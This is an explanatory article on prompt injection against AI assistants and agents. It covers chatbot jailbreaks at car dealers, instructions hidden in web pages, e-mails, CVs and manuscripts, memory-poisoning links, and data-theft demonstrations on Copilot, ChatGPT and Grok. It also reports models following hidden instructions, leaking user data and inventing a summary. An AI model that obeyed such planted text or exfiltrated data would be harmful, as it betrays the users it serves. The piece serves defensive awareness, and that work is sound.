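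One tactic is to claim authority. The Decoder reported that Colin Fraser posed as a manager at a car dealership and told its chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a luxury weekend at a resort and a car cover with his initials. Another user, Chris Bakke, got the chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar.

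The dealer removed the chatbot because, according to Motor1, it didn't want a legal dispute over the offer. It seems to have suffered little besides embarrassment, and Gizmodo reported that the chatbot did nothing that couldn't be undone. Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz, said the logs showed that people had worked on the chatbot for hours, that it resisted many of their attempts and that it never disclosed the dealership's confidential data. He was defending his own product, and a chatbot that resists most attempts can still make one expensive mistake. Luckily for the dealer, its chatbot apparently could make promises but not carry them out. If it had been able to search private records, as in OWASP's support-chatbot example, the same kind of message could have led to a breach.

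Motor1 later tried to buy a Ford Bronco for a dollar from chatbots at Ford dealers and failed. But this was an informal trial after the trick had been widely publicised, so it can't show whether those chatbots were better protected in general.

### What staff can learn from a transcript

An employee reading the Watsonville transcripts would have noticed the one-dollar Tahoe immediately. Fraser's discount would have been easier to miss, because it was $1,333, or about 7%, which a salesperson might well have agreed to. White's request for code would have stood out, but the employee couldn't have told from it whether White was curious, wanted free help with his work or was preparing an attack.

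People can recognise a typical jailbreak. To check their data, Shen and colleagues had three people independently sort a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 regular prompts. The three agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.925 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. But these were complete prompts from public collections, and half were jailbreaks. Agreement on what kind of text a prompt is also doesn't show why somebody used it, since the same prompt could come from a teenager showing off, a researcher or a criminal.

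Attacks on a customer-service chatbot are probably far rarer, so suspicion is much less reliable. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 conversations are attacks, and that a careful reader catches nine of them but wrongly suspects 1% of the rest. The reader will flag about 109 conversations, and about 100 of those will be innocent.

People with different aims can ask for the same thing in the same words, so reading a request more carefully won't always reveal its purpose. A teacher preparing a lesson on fraud, a security team planning to test its own staff, and a fraudster may all ask for a convincing phishing message. The teacher or the security team might explain what the message is for, but the fraudster can give the same explanation. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified account or an employer's written permission for a test, is usually more informative.

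Staff can establish what the chatbot did more easily than what the user intended, since the logs can show which records it disclosed or what price it promised. OWASP's first edition recommended reading inputs and outputs periodically for this purpose, but warned that this review is not itself a mitigation. Fullpath said it would use the Watsonville conversations to strengthen its chatbot. A dealer that finds Fraser's discount in its logs can stop the chatbot from negotiating prices, whether Fraser was joking or hoping to get the car.

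## How do documents, web pages, e-mails and links carry hidden instructions?

An indirect injection is often hidden in text that doesn't appear on the screen, whereas staff at the Watsonville dealership could read every message their chatbot received. Attackers don't need much skill to hide it, because ordinary web pages, e-mails and documents already contain plenty of text meant only for software.

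### Why a tool reads text that its user never sees

A web page reaches the browser as an HTML file, which contains the page's words and instructions for laying them out. The browser follows the layout instructions to draw the page. A summarising tool often skips this step and just extracts the words from the file and passes them to the model. This includes any words the browser would have drawn in white on a white background, like the candidate's hidden line in the CV.

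Much of this unseen text has a legitimate purpose. Web servers send headers ahead of each page to tell the browser, for example, what kind of file to expect. Programmers leave comments for each other in the HTML. Metadata provides a title and description for search engines and link previews. Designers also hide parts of the page itself, such as closed menus and picture descriptions for blind visitors. Hidden text alone is therefore not a sign of an attack, and a tool that discarded all of it would lose some useful material.

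An attacker can use any of these places, or write in the main part of the page and make the words hard to see. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the most common methods are shrinking the text to a single pixel, making its colour almost transparent, or marking it as hidden with standard web-design tools. An attacker can also put the text underneath a picture or beyond the edge of the window.

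Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that the standard e-mail format provides for headers, plain text and HTML, and that the user doesn't see all of it. A message may contain both a plain-text and an HTML version. The mail program normally shows only one of them, and the other may have different content.

A word-processor document may contain comments and deleted passages that the program is not displaying. A PDF stores characters together with their colour, size and position, so white text on a white page is still part of the file. A searchable scan contains a picture of the page, which the reader looks at, and a layer of text behind it, which software reads. The two should match, but whoever makes the file can change one without changing the other.

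Several assistants also let a link carry a prompt, which makes it easy to share a useful question. The address begins with the assistant's real website and ends with the prompt, with codes for spaces and punctuation. When someone clicks the link, the assistant opens with the prompt already in its input box and may run it immediately. Whoever made the link has in effect typed into the user's chat, so a hostile link is a direct injection even though the user didn't write the prompt.

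### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often such instructions occur on the public web. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They searched for these phrases in about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines. The three sources produced 31,206 matches in total.

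Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases, so a match is not necessarily an injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser and read the remaining doubtful cases one by one to decide whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only described one. They kept 15,387 instances, just under half of the matches.

This validation was only partly manual. The researchers automatically accepted every match in a header because they considered such a phrase very unlikely to be there for any other reason. Headers account for 7,887 of the confirmed instances, or just over half. The assumption is reasonable, but it means nobody judged those instances in context.

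A given web page is very unlikely to contain one of these injections, although Khodayari and colleagues call the phenomenon widespread. In Common Crawl, they found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, spread across only 285 hosts. They found more through Censys and Shodan, but those results can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched those services specifically for suspicious phrases.

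The instances are also repetitive. 54 templates account for 95% of them, and instances of the same template differ only in details of wording. The most common template, a request for random numbers, occurs 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story about a given topic, occurs on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts. The pages containing injections therefore probably far outnumber the people writing them.

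Site operators had put about four fifths of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites. Most of the rest were in material others had supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other visitor contributions. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, although some popular job-listing and shopping sites had higher rates.

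### What the hidden text asks for

Few of the instructions try to steal anything. The researchers sorted them into six broad aims:

| Aim | What the text typically asks a model to do | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system | Return random or corrupted output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect data | Refrain from copying personal details or training on the text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | Include a telltale word in its reply | 3,096 | 245 |
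| Override the task for no clear reason | Drop its task and do something unrelated | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate reputation | Praise a product, cite the site or write a positive review | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | Reveal its system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several aims. Khodayari and colleagues classify data protection and bot identification as defensive and disruption as offensive, but the line between them is less clear. Most of the disruptive text seems to target crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, and a site owner who asks a scraper for random numbers may only want to stop the scraping.

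Defensive text can still affect people who have done nothing wrong. For example, an applicant who lets an assistant fill in a job application may submit a word the employer planted to catch automated applications. The same study found 48 instances that promote a job candidate, on 23 hosts, so the recruiter's problem with the CV also occurs outside security demonstrations.

About 87% of the instances were invisible to readers. Of all the instances, 10,779 were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata. The other 4,608 were in the main part of a page, and the researchers loaded those pages again in January 2026 to check what a visitor would see. They found 2,703 instances hidden and only 236 visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared since October, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load.

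The most common way to hide the text was to give it a colour close to the background, followed in frequency by covering it with something else and placing it outside the visible part of the window. Many instances combined several methods. The colour test counted text as hidden if its contrast fell below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessible web pages, so some of the text may have been faint rather than invisible. Even so, a user who looks at a page before asking for a summary would miss nearly all of these instructions.

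### How often models followed the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They randomly selected 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the server's raw response with its headers, and a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. They read the reply from each of the 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

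| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed, such as OpenAI's GPT models | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The form of the page mattered at least as much as the model. Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Closed models followed almost none in the other three forms, which is why their overall rate is only 0.6%. In HTML, a model can see that a line is in a comment or matches the background colour. Plain text removes those clues, so the line looks like any other sentence on the page.

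Some of the apparent resistance came from runs that failed. HTML files and raw responses were too long for some models, and about a fifth of the runs with HTML and a quarter of those with raw responses ended in an error. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because converting a page to plain text discards its headers, so the models could not have followed any instructions placed there.

In six runs, a model pointed out the hostile instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

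These results apply to the crude, fixed wording the researchers found. They come from a single summarising task, and Khodayari and colleagues didn't test complete agents. A real agent might have better safeguards than a bare model, or might do more damage when it follows a hidden instruction.

The search covered only known English phrases in text, so it could miss new wording, other languages and instructions inside pictures. Common Crawl also has little material from behind logins. A hostile site could recognise an AI tool and send it a different page from the one it sends everyone else, including Common Crawl. The count of 15,387 is therefore a minimum for explicit injections, and the study can't show how many subtler ones exist.

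### Google's 32% increase

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched the same archive for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. It found a similar mixture of pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI tools away. One site hid a request that AI summaries include useful context for its readers. Another tried to send AI tools to a page of text that would never finish loading. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer, but these looked like experiments or pranks and were unlikely to succeed.

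The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Three months is also too short to establish a long-term trend, especially as the pages in the archive change from one version to the next.

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more for an attacker and attackers can automate more of their work. This argument is good, but it depends little on the 32% figure. Help Net Security notes that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that organised tools were behind them.

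### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant and asks it to summarise the page. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these buttons also ask the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and identified 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

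All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts went beyond asking for trust and tried to store whole passages of advertising. Ready-made software for such buttons is freely available, with the promise that it will help a website get cited in future AI answers.

Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The stored note is now in the context and looks like the finance chief's own preference, so the assistant recommends the company that planted it. The summary may have been good, which leaves the finance chief with no reason to connect it to the later advice.

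The finance chief is fictional, and Microsoft counted attempts without reporting how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the notes. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Its warning that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised" therefore applies to some readers at most. The evidence for the companies' intentions is much stronger, because the links contain the requests.

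### One click on a genuine Microsoft link

A pre-filled prompt can also steal data immediately. In an attack that the security company Varonis named Reprompt, the link led to Microsoft's real Copilot website. The user only had to click it for Copilot Personal, the consumer version, to run the prompt. The prompt directed Copilot to a server that the attacker controlled, and the server sent further instructions based on what Copilot had already disclosed.

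According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, an attacker could ask Copilot where the user lived, what holidays they had planned and which files they had opened that day. The exchange could continue after the user closed the chat. Copilot had safeguards against leaking data, but they didn't protect every step. Inspecting the original link wouldn't have revealed what information would leave the account, because the important instructions arrived later from the attacker's server.

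This was a demonstration by researchers, not a record of thefts from real users. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. In June 2026, however, Varonis announced a similar attack, SearchLeak, on Copilot Enterprise Search. That attack could be worse for an employer because the tool can reach any sensitive information its user has permission to open.

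### Phishing e-mails for two readers

Barracuda, which sells e-mail security, described hostile prompts inside harmless-looking e-mails in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). In October 2026 the company published an analysis of a campaign in which each message targeted both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. Mascellino (2026) gives the details in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

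The message had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a message by its sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment meant for the human reader, with the password in the body of the e-mail. Security software has difficulty inspecting such attachments, and opening this one would have led to malware or the theft of login details.

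If the recipient ignored the message, an assistant summarising the inbox might still follow the hidden instruction and describe the e-mail as genuine or urgent. This gave the attacker a second chance to deceive the recipient, through a tool they trusted. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was or establish how often an assistant would follow such an instruction.

Another of Barracuda's examples shows how this could cost a company money. A hidden block in an invoice told the assistant to include an urgent task in its summary to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who read only the summary would see the request in the assistant's usual format. The clues that give away many phishing messages, such as an odd greeting, would be missing because the assistant wrote the summary.

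Some senders hide text that contains no instructions, so a search for suspicious commands would not find it. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing e-mails in which the security company Sublime Security found long harmless passages in tiny type, including an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI spam filter would judge the message by these passages. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, saw a few dozen cases in one week but said "we did not see it work".

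### Requests for praise in research manuscripts

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a manuscript before they accept it, and some reviewers now give the job to an AI tool. In July 2025, the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 manuscripts from 14 institutions in eight countries. The requests were in white text or very small type, so a reviewer reading the manuscript normally would not have noticed them. They could only affect the review if the reviewer gave the file to an AI model.

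A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo who co-wrote one of the papers defended hiding the instructions as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI, which many conferences forbid. This would be more convincing if the hidden text had been a request for a telltale phrase, like the bot traps on websites. A request for praise doesn't expose a reviewer who uses AI, and it benefits the author if nobody finds it.

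The same idea has spread well beyond research. Khodayari and colleagues counted 502 attempts on the web to get positive reviews, mostly from search and customer support tools.

### What a user can check

None of these cases requires a user to read code, but each calls for a different check, and every check has gaps.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the full address of a link before clicking | A prompt after the address of an AI assistant | Prompts behind shortened links, and instructions that arrive after the click |
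| Copy a whole document into a plain-text editor | White, tiny or covered text | Text in pictures, and often comments, notes and metadata |
| View the source of a web page | Comments, metadata and text that the page conceals | Headers, text that loads later, and pages that a site sends only to AI tools |
| View the original of an e-mail | Its headers and every version of the message | Encoded parts, which look like random letters |
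| Look through the assistant's stored memories | Notes that the user never asked for | An attack that acts at once and stores nothing |

Links are the easiest of these to check. On a computer, resting the pointer on a link or button usually shows the address, and on most phones, holding a finger on the link does the same. The domain is genuine, so looking for a false one, as people do with phishing, won't reveal the problem, which is in the text after the domain. It is normal for that text to ask for a summary of a page, but a further request to remember a company, trust it or cite it in future conversations is not part of a summary.

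Varonis advises users to read any prompt that appears automatically before running it. That works if the assistant waits for the user to press a key, but it would not have stopped Reprompt, which started as soon as the user clicked the link. Somebody who wants a summary can avoid the button by opening the assistant and giving it the page's address. This avoids the prompt in the link, but the page itself could still contain an injection.

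To check a file, the user can copy all the text and paste it into a simple editor that ignores colour and size. The recruiter would probably have found the candidate's line this way. Text copied from a searchable scan comes from its text layer, so the user sees roughly what a tool would extract. But a recruiter is unlikely to do this for two hundred CVs, and may overlook one extra sentence in a long document even in plain black type.

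Searching the pasted text for words such as "AI", "assistant" or "instructions" is quicker, but an attacker can avoid those words or write in another language. According to Barracuda, attackers can also defeat a casual reading by inserting zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, or by using Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A user can see that such a string is out of place in a CV without knowing what it means, but long encoded passages are normal in the original source of an e-mail.

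Asking an assistant whether a file contains hidden instructions is not a reliable check, because the assistant has to read the same text and may follow it. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, which didn't ask the models to look for injections, even the closed models pointed one out only about a quarter of the time.

A user who finds hidden text still has to work out what it is for. Newsletters often hide a line that appears as a preview in the inbox, and a CV may contain an invisible list of skills that the applicant hopes a keyword search will find. Neither is an instruction to a model. The candidate's line was, and a recruiter who saw it in a text editor could understand it without technical knowledge.

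## What signs suggest that an assistant has been manipulated?

Few people check a file for hidden text before asking an assistant to summarise it, so a user's first clue to an attack is usually that the assistant behaves oddly. Assistants also behave oddly when nobody has attacked them, so a sign is stronger evidence of manipulation if it rarely has an innocent cause. The table lists the signs roughly from weakest to strongest, but the order is a matter of judgement and will vary between tools.

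| Sign | Innocent explanations | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that leaves the task | A model error, a leftover request from earlier in the chat, or a page the tool couldn't open | Compare the answer with the source |
| Unexplained praise for a product or source | Advertising, a promotional source, or a product that really is good | Ask again in a new chat with memory switched off |
| A sudden change of language or tone | A source in another language, a model update, or an old style setting | Look at the settings and the source |
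| An unexpected link, QR code or login request | A citation, or a session that has expired | Open the service from a bookmark instead |
| A request for secrets | A form that needs personal details | Look up what the provider says the tool may ask for |
| A memory the user did not create | A passing remark that the assistant saved, or another person using the account | Read the entry and, if possible, the chat it came from |
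| An action nobody asked for | A vague instruction, a scheduled task, or a colleague with access | Compare the tool's activity log with the request |

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for the company's browser agent, tells users to stop the task immediately if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or requests sensitive information. Straying off topic is often just a mistake, but the advice still makes sense because stopping a task usually does little harm.

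### Odd answers with ordinary causes

In 2024, Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. ChatGPT made up the entire summary. Willison traced the problem to The Verge's website, which blocked ChatGPT from reading its pages. ChatGPT should have reported that it couldn't open the article, but it guessed at the contents. Patel could tell the summary was wrong because he had written the article, but another reader might have believed it or blamed the page.

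The cause can also lie with the provider. In May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to Briefly's *Grok's "white genocide" obsession came from "unauthorized" prompt edit, xAI says*. Users could not have traced this manipulation to a file or web page of their own. A change to the system prompt can affect everyone who uses the tool, so it helps to check whether others report the same behaviour.

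Praise is harder to judge because it may be deserved. The finance chief in Microsoft's example had no reason to doubt a recommendation that came from a planted memory. Repeating the question with memory switched off can help show whether stored notes affected the answer, but replies also vary by chance, so one different answer proves little.

The strength of a sign depends on what the tool normally does. A shopping agent may reasonably ask for a delivery address. But Claude in Chrome is not allowed to enter sensitive data, and Anthropic offers a connection to the password manager 1Password that fills in logins without showing them to the model. If Claude asked a user with that connection to type a password into the chat, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

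An unrequested action is the strongest sign in the table, but only if the user knows what they requested. OpenAI warns that hidden text can more easily mislead an agent told to review e-mails and "take whatever action is needed". If the agent then unsubscribes from a newsletter or answers a supplier, the user also can't easily tell whether it was following a stranger's instruction or interpreting the user's own. After a narrow request, such as listing the unpaid invoices, any outgoing e-mail would be suspicious.

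### A false security alert inside a summary

In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on an attack that Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at the security company Permiso, had demonstrated on ChatGPT. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes what the user saw. The user opened a software project's description in Firefox and chose the option to have ChatGPT summarise the page. The reply contained a normal summary, followed by a notice about a new device on the user's account, Chrome on Linux in Pristina, with a link to click.

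The notice came from text that the researchers had added to the page. ChatGPT displayed it in its own formatting, with a live link and no label showing its source. In another version, the reply contained a QR code. Scanning the code with a phone bypasses the computer's protections. The user never sees the destination on the computer, where they could inspect an ordinary link before clicking it and a password manager might detect that a login page has the wrong address.

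The alert was out of place because there is no reason for a summary of a software project to include news about the reader's account. It was still plausible, since many services warn users about new devices. A user could check it by ignoring the link, opening the account settings separately and looking at the list of devices.

The researchers also tried a less dramatic version on a page about Kosovo. The summary ended with a link under the heading "Additional Resources". Many normal summaries end that way, so the same technique can produce an obvious sign or a very weak one, depending on what the attacker writes.

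ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server, so the server could record the user's internet address and browser type, and the time of the reply, even if the user clicked nothing.

Permiso shows the attack worked in its tests but gives no success rate. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the first report, of 29 April. It first classified a more detailed report as not applicable, then marked it as a duplicate of an issue already reported. Permiso published its findings on 29 May without saying whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, so the case is poor evidence of what ChatGPT does today. The lesson about misplaced alerts applies to any assistant that displays links from pages it has read.

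### Fake notices on genuine pages

A user may see a fake notice about an assistant even if nobody has injected anything into their chat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* describes pages on ChatGPT's genuine website that attackers made to look like an outage notice. The notice cited heavy traffic and urged visitors to download the desktop app, but the download was malware. Push Security, the security company that found the pages, said most scanning tools treated them as safe because of their address.

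In *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, Keverenge (2026) reports a similar scheme that used a custom assistant. The attackers named the assistant "Plus 5.6" to pass it off as a new ChatGPT model. It sent users to a fake security check that persuaded them to run a command on their Windows computers. The command could install malware with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone.

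In both cases the genuine address showed who hosted the page, but not who wrote the text on it. A demand to download a program or run a command is a strong sign of fraud, whether or not anyone has manipulated a model. The fraud may also begin outside the assistant. *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an email with a fake bill for $23.80 that led through a Google link to a copy of OpenAI's login page. In all these cases, the user can check the claim by going to the provider's site or app without using the link.

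### How many alarms are real?

Most people's sessions with an assistant are probably clean, so most alarms will be false, as with the customer-service transcripts. The following numbers are invented to show what that means for a user who has to decide how to respond. Suppose that attackers compromise 1 session in 1,000, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of compromised sessions and 5% of clean ones. Then 100,000 sessions would divide like this:

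| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is:

share = 80 ÷ (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%

A session that shows the sign is about 16 times as likely to be compromised as a random session, but it is still almost certainly clean.

There are about 63 alarms for every real attack. If the user spends a minute checking each one, finding an attack takes about an hour. If the user instead spends two hours changing passwords and disconnecting accounts after every alarm, the total rises to about 127 hours per attack, and most people would start ignoring the sign long before then. A weak sign therefore justifies only a quick check, unless that check finds something.

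An e-mail in the user's sent folder that nobody asked the agent to write is a much stronger sign. If it appeared in 20% of compromised sessions and 0.01% of clean ones (again, invented numbers), the same 100,000 sessions would produce 20 real alarms and about 10 false ones. With about two in three alarms real, the user would have good reason to take disruptive steps at once. But the sign would be absent from 80 of the 100 attacks, so a user who waited for strong signs would overlook most attacks.

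A sign's reliability also depends on how common attacks are. If the tool has just read files from strangers and the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, the weak sign is right about 14% of the time. For ordinary browsing, 1 in 1,000 is probably too high an estimate, given how few explicit injections Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web. The rate may be much higher for someone attackers have targeted.

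Two weak signs together are stronger evidence than one, but often by less than people expect. If a second sign had the same rates and was independent of the first, the chance of a real attack would rise from 1.6% to about 20%. But one harmless cause can easily produce both signs. For example, a page in French may lead an assistant to switch language and misunderstand the task.

### When data leaves without a warning

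The security company Adversa AI demonstrated an attack that gave the user very little to notice (*Zero-click Grok data theft*, 20 August 2026). The user asked Grok to summarise an ordinary-looking web page. Grok read the page and sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all their prompts from that conversation to a server the researchers controlled. The prompts in the demonstration included health information. The user didn't click on anything, and Grok didn't ask for confirmation or display a warning.

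The company's video shows on-screen traces of the code Grok ran and the web addresses it opened, and those addresses contained the user's details. A specialist who read the traces closely might have become suspicious. But most people who ask for a summary read only the summary, and many tools show similar technical activity during normal work. By the time a user could have read the addresses, the data would already have been sent.

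*Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes the stolen chat data as the user's "conversation history". That could suggest all the user's chats, but Adversa AI's detailed account refers only to the prompts in the current conversation. Their theft can still be serious if the user has spent an hour discussing an illness or a dispute at work.

Adversa AI says it reported the attack to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix, and didn't answer further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa AI sells protection for AI agents, and its account describes a demonstration, with no reports of real victims. Even so, the demonstration shows that a session can look clean and still be compromised. In such a case, the only limits on the loss would be what the tool could reach and what the user had told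 it.

### What a warning from the tool is worth

Providers also use automated checks to look for manipulation that users might miss. OpenAI says automated systems continuously scan for injections and block them. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that label text or actions as safe or suspicious. In Claude in Chrome, one classifier checks incoming content and another checks each action before it runs. When a classifier flags a risk, the tool either blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval.

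A warning from such a system deserves more attention than a strange tone, because the classifier may have examined text hidden from the user. It can still be a false alarm. At the invented rate of 1 compromised session in 1,000, a classifier that caught 80% of attacks would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,250 clean sessions for at least half its alarms to be real. But pausing takes little time, so a user gains little by overriding a warning before checking the action.

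Users can infer much less from the absence of a warning than from its presence. Adversa AI's demonstration on Grok, for example, produced no warning. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for its current configuration, measured in its own tests with known effective techniques. This suggests strong protection against those techniques, but the company warns that new attacks may fall outside its tests. It also says that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do.

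A model's reply may also include a warning about an injection. This is useful, particularly if it quotes the suspicious line so that the user can look for it in the source. The attack may still have succeeded, since some models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests flagged an instruction and followed it anyway.

The location of a warning can also help show whether it is genuine. Text inside a reply may come from a page the assistant has read, as the false device alert did, while a pause in the application's own controls is harder for a web page to imitate. If the location is unclear, the user can consider what the warning tells them to do. Advice to stop a task is safe to follow even if the warning is false, but a request for a password or an instruction to scan a code needs checking through another route, however official it looks.

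### Asking the chat whether it was attacked

Asking an assistant whether it has been manipulated is an unreliable test, because the suspected instruction is still in the context and can shape the answer. An injection may even supply a reassuring reply for the assistant to give. The model also has no dependable record of why it wrote an earlier sentence, so its explanation may only be a plausible guess.

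A user who asks an assistant "Were you hacked?" can get a confident yes or no without learning much, partly because chance affects the answer. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities differently each time, given the same prompt. The model may also be unable to see other parts of the application, such as a filter that removed something before the reply reached the screen.

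An assistant's admission of doubt is more informative than its reassurance. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that chatbots may judge their own confidence poorly, but when one admits low confidence, that is a good sign that its answer can't be trusted. The research was about the accuracy of answers rather than attacks, so it can be applied to manipulated assistants only with caution.

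OpenAI has tried to make models more candid by training them to confess to bad behaviour. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, which summarises a December 2025 MIT Technology Review article, the researchers rewarded these confessions only for honesty and didn't penalise the model for what it admitted. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the early results promising, but other researchers questioned how far to trust even a model trained this way. A model that has mistaken a stranger's instruction for the user's, as can happen in prompt injection, may also have no misbehaviour to confess, because it is supposed to follow the user's instructions.

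Users learn more from questions whose answers they can check elsewhere. They can ask which pages the assistant opened and compare its answer with the activity log, or ask for the exact passage behind a strange recommendation and look for it in the document. If they can't find the passage, the assistant may have made it up, or the passage may be in hidden text.

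## How often do people notice an attack, and does training help?

Most people didn't notice the attacks in the first large experiment on the question. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly set up to go wrong. Participants given the weakest warning reported anything unusual in 8.6% of tasks and correctly described the attack in 2.7%. Nobody seems to have tested whether training raises these rates. Anti-phishing training, which has a much longer history, had very little effect in a large recent trial.

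### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One might expect this group to do well, because nearly nine in ten had a degree, two in five worked in IT or another technical job, and half used LLMs every day. Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of the nine tasks. Each task gave them a role, such as a manager choosing between job candidates, and files or a mailbox to work with. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about attacks.

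Five of the tasks contained an indirect injection. In one, an invisible layer in a CV exaggerated a candidate's qualifications. In another, hidden text in a depression questionnaire caused the agent to report a dangerously high score for a patient who wasn't severely ill. The other three injections were in a job advertisement, a programmer's code and a web page.

Three tasks corrupted the agent's memory. In the first, a false guide in the agent's reference documents led it to recommend a malicious software package. In the second, a hostile e-mail got it to send out personal information and then delete the evidence. In the third, a secretary agent copied a remark about heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking, which is a leak but hardly an attack, since it required no action by an outsider. The last of the nine tasks corrupted the agent's actions. The description of a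 ride-booking tool caused the agent to add $10 to a competitor's fare.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of test runs before the study. The results therefore measure how often people notice an attack that has already succeeded, but not how often such attacks succeed against current agents.

### What 8.6% and 2.7% count

Participants could report anything in the agent's output that seemed unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. Participants who gave either answer then described the problem, and the researchers counted it as correctly identified only if the description matched the actual attack. Someone who only thought a cover letter read strangely would count towards the 8.6% but not the 2.7%.

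The paper's summary gives 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is almost certainly a share of tasks. The figure comes from the 183 people who saw the weakest of three warnings. No whole number of people out of 183 equals 8.6%, but 47 of their 549 tasks does. On the same basis, 2.7% is 15 tasks. Across all three groups, participants noticed something in 14.1% of tasks, and 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed something at least once. The paper also contains a second, conflicting set of group sizes, but only the set printed with the results reproduces the percentages.

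The 8.6% is hard to interpret because every task contained a manipulation. Some people will find something odd even in the work of an agent that hasn't been manipulated, and without clean tasks for comparison, we can't tell how many of the 47 reports were of this kind. The 2.7% is less affected by this problem, because few people would describe the right attack by luck. But most users don't need to identify the attack to avoid harm. A manager who distrusts a ranking and rereads the CVs avoids it without knowing about invisible text.

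### Warnings that people overlooked or found reassuring

Li and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three warnings. The first was a notice at the start of the experiment, like a cookie banner. The second was an icon and a short warning beside every reply. The third was a dialog box that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious and stayed until the participant acknowledged it.

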